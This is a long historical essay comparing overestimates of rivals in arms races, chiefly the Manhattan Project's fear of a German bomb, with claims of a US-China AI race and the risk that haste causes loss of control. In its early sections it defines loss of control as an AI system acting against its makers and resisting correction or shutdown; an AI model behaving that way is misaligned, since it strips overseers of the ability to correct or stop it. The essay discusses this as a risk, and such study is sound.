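# Overestimating Rivals in Arms Races: The German Bomb, the Bomber and Missile Gaps, and the AI Race

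## What it means to overestimate a rival

To overestimate a rival is to believe that it has more weapons than it does, could build them sooner than it could, or has decided to build them when it has not. The best-known cases are American and come from arms races, in which states build up their forces in response to one another. During the Second World War, scientists in the United States feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In the late 1950s, many American officials and analysts believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that can reach another continent. Both fears helped drive urgent weapons programs, and both proved wrong.

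The same question now arises about artificial intelligence. Politicians and company heads describe the United States and China as racing to build the most powerful systems, and some researchers think that rushing could lead people to lose control of what they build. A government might accept some of that danger to avoid the danger of a rival getting there first. If it is wrong about the rival, it has taken the risk for nothing, and its haste may give the rival a reason to start racing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-led AI project, describes two ways leaders could make this mistake. They could believe in a race that does not exist, or misjudge how close a real one is.

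### Frontier AI and the fear of losing control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. But on 29 September 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, President Trump directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "Artificial Intelligence". An American official who claims a lead in super intelligence may therefore mean a lead in AI of any kind, and a listener who knows only the technical meaning could overestimate what either country has.

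Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. The work of preventing this is called alignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would make alignment harder because building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so those who ignore safety may finish first and the others have less time to solve the problem. It also conjectures that officials in such a race might tolerate a ten per cent or greater chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the psychology behind this conjecture, since participants who were behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often than others did. But those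 participants were responding to their real position in a game, whereas governments respond to an estimate of their position.

### Three errors in judging a rival

A judgment about a rival has three parts: what it has now, what it could build by a given date, and what it intends to build. Each part can be wrong while the others are right. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on Soviet forces, records errors of all three kinds in American estimates of the Soviet Union in 1950, the year after the first Soviet nuclear test.

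In a memorandum of August 1950, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs it could use against the continental United States. Garthoff writes that the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. U.S. intelligence agencies also forecast Soviet production, expecting about 200 bombs by mid-1954 and raising that to 245 within months. Garthoff calls the figure of 200 somewhat inflated. The agencies also assessed Soviet intentions. In November 1950 they warned that Soviet leaders might deliberately provoke a general war at any time through 1954, and they expected Soviet relative strength to peak in about 1952. The absence of war proves little by itself about what Soviet leaders intended, but in January 1952 the agencies judged a deliberate attack that year unlikely.

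These parts call for different evidence. Analysts can sometimes photograph and count weapons, and they can estimate the limits of future output from factories and raw materials. A decision leaves less evidence, and the people who made it can reverse it. Analysts are therefore tempted to infer intention from capability, assuming that a rival able to do something will do it. In April 1950 CIA analysts resisted this inference, judging that even 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. Every military intelligence office and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and two months later the CIA gave way under pressure.

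### Intelligence estimates and their readers

The American government's most formal judgment of a rival is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which the National Intelligence Council produces and describes as the intelligence agencies' most authoritative written judgment on national security. The Congressional Research Service explains the process in *Intelligence Estimates* (2011). The council circulates terms of reference that define the questions and divide up the work. One or more analysts then write a draft using the agencies' intelligence, including agents' reports, intercepted signals, overhead images and foreign media. Senior officials from all the agencies review the draft, sometimes at great length, before the agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence consider it. An agency that disagrees can record its view in the text or in a footnote. The finished estimate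 goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees, and its conclusions count as the director's official position.

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) covers foreign developments and does not compare them with American forces. A gap is a rival's claimed lead over one's own side, so someone else has to assess the American side. The Congressional Research Service gives an example of the problems this can cause. In late 1990, intelligence assessments, though not a formal NIE, suggested that a war with Iraq would last at least six months and cause many casualties, and several senators voted against authorizing it largely for that reason. The ground war ended in days. A former staffer said that the senators' committee had never received an assessment comparing American and Iraqi forces, and that nobody had told its members about the use of stealth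 aircraft.

Estimates do not always change minds. Garthoff thinks the CIA's analysis carried little weight in the first years of the Cold War because policymakers had largely settled their view of Soviet aims by mid-1946. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials concluded that National Intelligence Estimates had rarely weighed heavily in policy decisions, though readers often used them to promote their own agendas. The Congressional Research Service observes that agencies' own perspectives can also shape an estimate, for instance when a judgment about a threat affects the size of American forces.

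That last point has some bearing on AI. On 4 October 2026 Trump put the current director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). He now answers for American estimates of foreign AI and also leads the body responsible for staying ahead of it. It is too early to know whether his second role will affect the estimates.

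Cold War analysts also overestimated deliberately. Garthoff explains that they often hedged toward the most plausible worst case, because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would bring only too much insurance. For several years, the worst case put the Soviet capability to attack a year and a half to two years away, and the projected date kept moving back as time passed. The reasoning is sound if extra insurance costs only money, but much weaker if the insurance is itself dangerous, as people who fear loss of control think a hurried AGI project would be.

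### The security dilemma and the crash program

Garthoff also faults the drafters of the estimates for almost always treating Soviet plans as fixed and hardly ever considering that Soviet leaders were partly reacting to the United States. The Congressional Research Service's account suggests one reason for this: analyzing American plans in detail has traditionally not been the intelligence agencies' job.

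Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. John Herz, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states cooperate more easily when being exploited would do them little harm, when each expects the other to cooperate, when defence has the advantage over attack, and when a state can arm for defence without appearing to prepare for attack.

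One of Jervis's examples is a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, or if both did. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The author therefore recommended building. He left out the case in which neither country built, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

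The security dilemma matters, Charles Glaser writes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, because it explains how states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. This can happen even when neither side is mistaken about the facts. Competition can also start from a false estimate. One side begins to arm against a program that does not exist or is far smaller than it believes, and the rival, seeing this, may then start a real one. That makes the estimate more accurate, so it is hard to show that it was ever wrong.

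The most common policy response to such an estimate is a crash program, a project that takes priority over other goals and receives whatever money it needs to finish as early as possible. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield calls this a "sprint", with spending that reaches 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product in the peak year, as it did in the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. He estimated the equivalent for the United States in 2022 at about $84 billion a year.

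### Belfield's two mistaken sprints

Belfield, who worked on catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge, wrote for people concerned about the dangers of AI. Most of them already feared an AI race, and he wanted to show how they might come to demand one anyway.

Belfield's evidence is the Manhattan Project and the American ICBM build-up of 1957 to 1962. In both, he argues, gifted and well-meaning people believed that they were in an existential race with a totalitarian state, but the other state had chosen not to race. Germany decided against a crash program in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided against a large ICBM force in 1958. The main effect of the American effort was to create dangerous weapons sooner. Belfield thinks it plausible that the bomb came a decade early and the missiles about five years early, though any such figure is a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

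Belfield was also struck by how familiar the people seemed. Daniel Ellsberg, who analysed nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, recalled that he and a colleague in their late twenties did not join its generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield had heard people in AI safety say the same about their own pensions. He worried that they would one day perceive an "AGI gap", a chance of more than ten per cent that an unsafe or malicious opponent would reach AGI first, and would use their authority to support a crash program. He thought the most likely form was an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. He did not dismiss the reasons for that fear, which include the shortage of alignment researchers in China and the prospect of authoritarian governments using advanced AI.

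The most important of Belfield's three lessons is to check that there is a race. He argues that people should be highly confident a rival has a crash program under way before they call for one or join one. He suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, and checking the location and use of large numbers of AI chips, government spending, and reports from spies and open sources.

Belfield also advises caution about secrecy, since in both of his cases officials used it to protect a false belief. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that there was no German bomb to deter, and he kept quiet about his reasons under threat of deportation. Belfield does not oppose all secrecy, and he approved of AI companies that release models in stages. He worries about people who are told there is a race but are not allowed to see the evidence.

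The remaining lesson was that experts should not give up their power easily. This puzzled one reader, who commented below the post that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that scientists should not join the call for a race on the assumption that it will happen anyway, because governments need their advocacy and labour. He added that they should be ready to leave once it becomes clear that there is no race. He cited the hydrogen bomb, which J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and others strongly opposed in 1949 and then continued to work on.

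Another reader raised the more serious objection that scepticism was not obviously the right response in 1939, because so much about Germany was uncertain and the worst possibility was a Nazi monopoly of nuclear weapons. Belfield agreed, and had already written in the post that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew. So he calls their belief a mistake but leaves open whether their decision was reasonable at the time. He thought it more telling that the build-ups continued after accurate information arrived.

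*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), which Belfield and a co-author wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes the case to policymakers more cautiously. It accepts that some sprints are justified, and that even a mistaken one need not be dangerous or wasteful. It borrows from Glaser the idea of suboptimal arming, a build-up that fits badly with the state's actual security situation, and asks governments to collect more intelligence on rivals' capabilities and intentions. It expects particular trouble with AI because software is harder to verify than missiles or bombers. The AI researcher Missy Cummings has pointed out that a country can fake progress fairly easily and so lead others to spend heavily on copying something that may be unachievable. The article judged talk of an AI gap with China to be overheated, since the United States and its allies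 dominated chip production, influential research and talent. That judgment was about 2022 and may not hold now.

Neither piece measures how often states make this error. When a reader objected that Belfield had picked two cases that suited his lessons, he agreed that the post was quite inadequate as proof of a general pattern. It relied mainly on two books, and he had not tried to find out whether mistaken sprints were more common than mistaken failures to sprint. He had wanted to give machine-learning researchers who knew little history a story to remember when someone told them they were in a race. He knew of errors in the other direction, including one mentioned in the post, the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb.

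## The German atomic bomb that was not being built

The Manhattan Project, the earlier of Belfield's two mistaken sprints, grew out of openly published discoveries. In December 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn, working in Berlin with Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons can split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission that releases a great deal of energy. Hahn published the result almost at once. In the spring of 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris showed that each fission also releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, so uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret, tried and failed to persuade the French team not to publish. Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that on 29 April 1939 the New York Times ran an article on the possibility of large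 fission explosions. A secret meeting on fission took place in Germany the same day, and a secret project in the war office followed.

### The evidence from Germany

Nobody on the Allied side had seen a German bomb program, but there were many signs of one. German scientists had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, was still in Germany. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that from the spring of 1940 a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. By invading Norway that April, Germany also gained the world's main plant for heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons and so helps a reactor run. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Allied scientists had good reasons to worry that Germany was ahead.

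The heavy water was the most concrete of these signs, but it was misleading. Ord explains that the Germans depended on it for the reactor they wanted to build because they had mismeasured the properties of graphite, perhaps by using impure samples. Their eagerness for heavy water therefore came partly from a mistake that held them back, since it led them to rule out graphite, the material that the American reactors would mainly use.

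Little other information came out of Germany, which was consistent with either a secret program or no program. In 1940, Soviet physicists had correctly inferred that the United States was doing secret work when the names of prominent Americans began to disappear from the journals. But in 1942 German scientists openly published their work on neptunium, which decays into plutonium, a material that can fuel a bomb. A government running a crash program would probably have stopped them.

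### From Einstein's letter to a crash program

Szilard and other émigré scientists in the United States decided to warn President Roosevelt in a letter dated 2 August 1939 and signed by Albert Einstein. Its evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, whose father was a senior official in the German Foreign Ministry, worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a Uranium Committee. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources, and the United States spent only about $15 million on the whole effort over the next three years.

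The British moved faster because two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need very little uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and separating it out is extremely laborious. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they told the British government that it was quite possible nobody in Germany had yet seen this, and they urged secrecy so that no rumour would set a German scientist thinking. They also urged Britain to start production as soon as possible. They argued that no shelter would protect a population against such a bomb, so the best reply to a German one was the threat of another. This argument did not depend on a German bomb being likely.

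A British government committee, code-named MAUD, developed the idea and reported in mid-1941 that a bomb was feasible. According to the text on the Nuclear Museum's site, the committee knew that the Germans had taken great trouble to secure heavy water. It now thought heavy water useful only for processes unlikely to be of immediate value in war, but it allowed that the Germans might have realized this too, since its own line of work would suggest itself to "any capable physicist". The committee also had a reason for building the bomb that did not depend on Germany, which was that even if the war ended first, no nation would want to risk being without such a weapon.

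Britain sent the report to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the Uranium Committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley what the British had found, and both argued for going ahead. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science for Roosevelt, took up their case. On 9 October 1941, Roosevelt approved only research and an estimate of what a bomb would cost; construction would need his further consent.

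Bush also asked the physicist Arthur Compton to lead a review, partly to check the British findings. The review examined the bomb's destructive power and its critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but it did not consider Germany. Although American officials had learned a great deal about the bomb between 1939 and 1941, they had learned very little about their rival.

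On 22 June 1942 Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, and "we dare not discount their knowledge", they should be dropping bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. He had no access to intelligence about the German program, and in the same memorandum he asked for more intelligence work on it. He was also arguing for a faster American project, which he was helping to run.

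In September 1942 the project received top priority and a new head, General Leslie Groves. Over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three. Spending reached Belfield's sprint level of 0.4 per cent in 1944, and that June the project employed just over 125,000 people. Ord puts the total cost at $1.83 billion, roughly nine days of American war spending.

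### What Germany was doing

The German effort, known as the Uranium Club, began in earnest under the army's weapons office when war broke out in September 1939. The army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics and installed one of its own physicists, Kurt Diebner, as director, but the research stayed scattered among several institutes. The scientists knew their work might lead to weapons. In 1940 Weizsäcker suggested to the army that a reactor could produce a new element for them.

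By January 1942 the army had concluded that fission would not contribute much to the war, and it handed the research to a civilian council. On 26 February Heisenberg spoke to senior officials about what uranium could do. The surviving text, *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, describes pure uranium-235 as an explosive of "unimaginable force". Heisenberg added that a working reactor would yield a second explosive, element 94 (plutonium), which would be much easier to obtain. He also observed that American research seemed to be concentrating on uranium-235. Compton was therefore right that the Germans knew the main routes to a bomb.

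On 4 June 1942, Albert Speer, Hitler's new armaments minister, and the men in charge of weapons production for the three armed services heard Heisenberg speak. In his memoir, *Inside the Third Reich* (1970), Speer recalls asking how nuclear physics could be used to make a bomb. Heisenberg answered that the scientific problem was solved in principle, but that production would take at least two years even with the fullest support. He thought America probably had a head start. Speer asked the scientists what they needed, and some weeks later they requested several hundred thousand marks and small amounts of metal. Annoyed that they had asked for so little, he suggested one or two million. By comparison, the army had spent 550 million marks on its large rocket between 1937 and 1940.

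The timeline in *Are you really in a race?* dates Hitler's decision against an atomic program to June 1942. Speer's account only partly supports this. He reported to Hitler on 23 June, the day after Compton wrote his memorandum, but "only very briefly", because he knew Hitler's habit of pushing fantastic projects. He writes that the report confirmed Hitler's existing view that there was not much profit in the matter. Fission comes up once in some 2,200 recorded points from their conferences. Speer says he dropped the bomb project that autumn, at the physicists' suggestion, after they told him it would take three or four years. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats the June meeting as decisive but does not mention Hitler. It seems more accurate to say that in 1942 the army, the physicists and Speer each declined to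 scale the research up, and Hitler never overruled them. This does not change Belfield's larger point that Germany had no crash program.

Belfield's post also says the Germans stopped partly because Heisenberg failed to guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. Speer says that Heisenberg gave no final answer on whether the reaction might run out of control, and that the idea displeased Hitler. But Speer also remembers Hitler joking about it and does not give it as a reason for stopping.

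Speer wrote his memoir after twenty years in prison for war crimes and presents himself in it as a capable manager surrounded by amateurs, so he is not a neutral witness. He is also inconsistent, first suggesting that an all-out effort might have produced a bomb in 1945 and then saying that 1947 was the earliest possible date. His account of Germany's uranium is more persuasive than these estimates. He says that in 1943, when Portugal stopped supplying the ore used for armour-piercing ammunition, he released the uranium stock of about 1,200 metric tons to make ammunition. If that is right, the ministry responsible for weapons had given up on a bomb.

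Speer mentions the air raids, the strained economy and the Nazi prejudice against "Jewish physics" among the reasons for the German project's slow progress. In *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of a recent history of the project, Cameron Reed (2025) adds poor coordination and political infighting. Technical errors also slowed the work. According to Ord, the Germans did not try the most efficient arrangement of uranium in a reactor until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

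Time probably mattered most. Reed notes that the turning point for both sides came between autumn 1941 and mid-1942, when they moved in opposite directions. The Germans concluded that a bomb would be too difficult to make during the war, while the Americans prepared for a war long enough for a bomb to decide it. Both sides knew much the same basic physics, but they reached opposite decisions because they disagreed about how hard the work would be and how long the war would last. Compton could not have discovered this difference by reasoning from what the Germans knew.

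### Farm Hall and the dispute over motive

After the war several of the scientists gave a more flattering explanation. From July 1945 the Allies held ten of the German scientists for six months at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. When the prisoners learned of Hiroshima on 6 August, Heisenberg at first guessed that some American dilettante was bluffing. That evening Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Hahn said he did not believe it. Erich Bagge, a younger member of the group, later told Diebner that Weizsäcker might be speaking for himself but not for everyone.

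Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), defended a version of Weizsäcker's claim, arguing that Heisenberg knowingly held the project back. Some evidence supports him. Heisenberg had spoken of explosives of unimaginable power in February 1942, yet in June he discouraged a minister who offered him money. At Farm Hall he said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb.

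Jeremy Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, reject the claim. They ask why Weizsäcker, if he objected on principle, had volunteered his weapon idea to the army. They also cite a 1959 letter from Max von Laue, a fellow prisoner who had done no fission work. Laue remembered the group developing this "version" at the dinner table, with Weizsäcker taking the lead, and did not recall hearing any ethical point of view.

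Their other argument concerns what Heisenberg understood. When Hahn asked him how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, Heisenberg said he had never worked it out, then tried. A kilogram contains about 10^24 nuclei, and if each fission sets off two more, about 80 rounds of doubling will split them all. He assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between fissions and moves at random, so that over 80 steps it would drift about 6 × √80, or 54 centimetres. He took this as the radius of the bomb and put the weight at about a ton. A sphere of that size would in fact weigh about 13 tons, and his method was also wrong. The critical mass is the amount needed for enough neutrons to cause another fission before they escape, and it is far smaller. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that Heisenberg had done the proper calculation during the war. He presented the outlines of one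 eight days after his conversation with Hahn.

The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, is more lenient about the physics, attributing much of the confusion at Farm Hall to a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been completely outdone. He also argues that by the summer of 1942 nobody in Britain or the United States understood bomb physics comprehensively. Reed disagrees, pointing out that Frisch and Peierls, the MAUD committee and Compton's review had all dealt with critical mass and the practical engineering by the end of 1941. It is hard to call the two sides level, since the Germans apparently had not done the calculation that made a bomb look practical to the Allies.

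The dispute over motive matters less for estimating a rival because private scruples leave almost no evidence for an outsider to find, while shortages and a crowded war economy do. Heisenberg later claimed that in 1941 he had tried to let Allied scientists know, through the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Reed remarks that such a message would probably have looked like disinformation and encouraged the Allies to carry on.

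### How the Allies looked for a German bomb

Ord is surprised that the British and Americans spied so little on the German program, given that fear of it was a main reason for their own. They put far more effort into sabotage. Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water cells in February 1943, and a year later saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining stock towards Germany. It is unclear whether Germany ever received enough heavy water for a plutonium program.

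*The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account from Military History Now, reports that by the summer of 1942 the British knew from a senior Norwegian at the plant that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, the physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. This suggested experiments rather than production. The article goes too far in implying that the atomic age might have been prevented if the British had shared this news. A uranium-235 bomb needs no heavy water, so the deliveries could not rule out a separation plant somewhere else.

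By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress toward a bomb. The British had better networks than the Americans in Germany and in neutral countries, and one of their sources was Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a German scientific publisher. They could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, which would have been odd if he were running a secret weapons project. They also saw no sign of the industrial plants that a bomb would require. The Americans were spending most of the Manhattan Project's budget on such plants and knew how hard they would be to hide.

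Groves had set up his own intelligence group only in late 1943. When the British passed on their conclusion, he agreed that a German bomb was unlikely. But in January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal Sir John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". According to repeated reports, Germany had enough uranium, and its scientists had shown an early interest. Groves wanted both facts explained away before he accepted the conclusion. They could not be, because they were true, but they showed only that Germany could have started a program, not whether it had, which was what the British evidence concerned.

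Groves also feared that Germany might use radioactive material as a weapon even without a bomb. Under a plan called Operation Peppermint, the Americans sent Geiger counters to Britain before the Normandy landings of June 1944 in case the Germans had contaminated the beaches, but they had not.

Preston (2017) attributes the Allied mistake to incomplete information. Analysts had only fragments from many sources and did not know until shortly before Germany's surrender that there was no threat. This explains the mistake better in 1942 than in 1944, when the British and the Americans had much the same fragments but differed over how much proof they needed. American officials were already changing what they told others. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that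 it had been in one "in the early part of this effort". That November the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies into Europe to examine German laboratories, found that there was no bomb.

### Whether the 1941 decision was reasonable

Einstein came to regret his letter. Belfield's post says, without giving a source, that he called it the greatest mistake of his life. The chemist Linus Pauling recorded a version of the remark after a conversation in 1954, in which Einstein added that the danger of the Germans making the bomb had been some justification. He may also have blamed himself too much, because his letter produced only a weak committee, and the British calculations and Oliphant's visit were needed to turn that into a serious project.

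Roosevelt's decision in October 1941 looks sound given what he knew. Competent scientists had told him that a bomb was feasible, Germany had the people and the uranium to try, and nobody could show that Germany was not trying. A German monopoly would have been a catastrophe. Speer was sure that Hitler would not have hesitated to use atomic bombs against England. Roosevelt approved only research, which was cheap by the standards of the war and which he could stop.

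Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States making such an investment without credible reports of a German project. He concludes that without that fear there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards. The MAUD committee's other argument weakens this conclusion, because it gave governments a reason to want the bomb whether or not anyone else was building one. Still, it is doubtful that they would have funded the bomb at that speed without the fear of a German one.

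The 1942 decision to scale up is harder to defend than the 1941 decision. It committed far more money, it came just as the Germans were giving up on a bomb, and its case about Germany still rested on Compton's assumption that the Germans would do what he would have done. Going ahead was probably still right, given how little the Allies knew that summer. But the Americans then waited more than a year to set up a group to find out whether the assumption was true.

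## Risks the Manhattan Project accepted and why it continued

American scientists took dangerous steps while officials knew little about Germany's work. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the Manhattan Project as an example of a race in which developers give up safety for speed. The paper argues that the project put speed ahead of safety partly because the American government did not know how far Germany had got. Its main evidence is Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. The paper says he wrote this to Roosevelt, but Newsweek printed the remark in March 1947, almost two years after Roosevelt died. The remark is also about whether to start the project, not how carefully to run it. The risks the project took are a better test of the claim.

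### The reactor in Chicago

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium stacked under the stands of the University of Chicago's football stadium. Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, had meant to build the reactor in woods outside the city. When a labour dispute delayed construction there, he let Fermi build it on campus without asking the university's president, whom he expected to refuse. The pile had no radiation shield and no cooling system.

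The danger was that the reaction would run away before anyone could stop it. A splitting nucleus releases nearly all its neutrons at once, and if those alone could sustain the reaction, the power would multiply many times within a second. But a small fraction, less than one per cent, emerges seconds later. Fermi kept the pile so near its balance point that the reaction could not grow without these late neutrons. The power therefore rose slowly enough for people to push neutron-absorbing rods back in. The reasoning was sound, but nobody had operated a reactor before, and more than three million people lived in the city.

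Fear of Germany probably explains this decision better than it explains any of the later ones. That June, Compton had written that German bombs might fall in 1943. If he believed it, even a short wait for the remote site would have seemed dangerous. He was also in a hurry to show that his laboratory's route to a bomb would work.

Germany never got a reactor to run. In *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used wartime records and measurements of surviving uranium cubes to reconstruct the pile that Heisenberg's group built in April 1945. In a self-sustaining reactor, each generation of neutrons at least replaces the one before, a ratio of 1 or more. In their simulation, the German pile reached 0.94. Heisenberg claimed after the war that a little more uranium would probably have been enough. The researchers calculate that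 he needed about twice as much uranium and more than twice as much heavy water, and that Germany did not have enough of either.

Their work also suggests that the Germans were right to reject the graphite they had, although the decision has been described as a mistake. German manufacturers made graphite from a coke that contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had also ruled out graphite in February 1941, but changed their minds when a Pennsylvania coke with unusually little boron became available later that year.

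The success in Chicago raised a new fear among the Americans. Reactors also produce highly radioactive material, which an enemy could use to poison food supplies, and some scientists worried that the Germans had been running reactors for years. By mid-1943, Ord reports, leading atomic scientists had begun theoretical work on an American weapon of this kind. They compared isotopes by how easily a reactor could make them, how radioactive they were and how readily human organs absorbed them. Fear of Germany clearly caused this dangerous work, which stopped after further analysis suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try such an attack.

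### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group under Oppenheimer was studying whether a fission bomb could set off a much larger fusion bomb. Edward Teller, a member of the group, noticed that either bomb would create temperatures never before seen on earth. He worried that the heat might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans, which would then spread around the world. Oppenheimer told Compton about the danger. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton drove him to a lake so they could talk in secret.

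Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk such a disaster. In a 1959 magazine article about the conversation, Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance had been more than about three in a million, and that it was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a chance of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations.

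The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region of air produced more energy than it lost. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, which heats the air nearby and may cause more such collisions. But at the temperatures this requires, electrons have come loose from their atoms, and they radiate energy as they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without heating the next layer.

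Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this calculation in a classified report in 1946, after the United States had exploded several atomic bombs. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that the nuclei would react every time they touched. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at more than a hundred billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, and no bomb then under consideration could heat a large enough volume of air to that temperature. In a larger fireball, escaping radiation would also take energy from the hot electrons, cooling the air further. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work highly desirable because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

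Compton's threshold caused a dispute in 1975, when a radiation physicist named Horace Dudley repeated it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, replied that there had never been any such probability. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying that ignition was "simply impossible". Bethe was very probably right about the physics. The calculation also gives a ratio of losses to gains, which there is no obvious way to convert into odds of three in a million. Buck's figure may reflect Compton's memory of his own caution more than any calculation.

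Ord criticizes how the scientists checked the ignition calculation. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and they had reasons to want the calculation to rule out ignition. He compares their work with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which an American fusion bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The comparison is a fair warning about confident calculations, but the ignition calculation was better protected against this particular error because it assumed that reactions would happen whenever there was doubt. Ord suggests that the project could have set up a team to work through the problem independently, or one to make the strongest case against proceeding.

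Compton thought igniting the atmosphere would be worse than a Nazi victory, so fear of Germany did not make him willing to accept any risk of it. That fear had more effect on how well physicists checked the risk, because secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the work. It also gave the Americans no good reason to hurry past the risk, because, as Ord points out, a secret German program could have caused the same disaster. If Teller had been right, building the bomb first would have protected nobody, and it would have been sensible to warn the Germans.

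Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller privately urged the government to delay and that he and others remained worried until after the first test, but Ord says the further calculations convinced Teller. Bethe remembered that the question was settled long before the test and that Fermi was joking when he offered to take bets on the end of the world.

### The Trinity test

The first atomic bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the decision to go ahead with the test despite Teller's fears as evidence that American spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance. Their claim about Germany may hold for some decisions made in 1942, but it cannot directly explain this one, because there was no longer a German program to be uncertain about. The deadline that mattered by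 then was political, because Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and Groves wanted him to have the result.

The Trinity explosion also drew up soil and scattered it as radioactive dust over people in ranches and small towns downwind. The Army evacuated nobody and put out a cover story that an ammunition depot had exploded.

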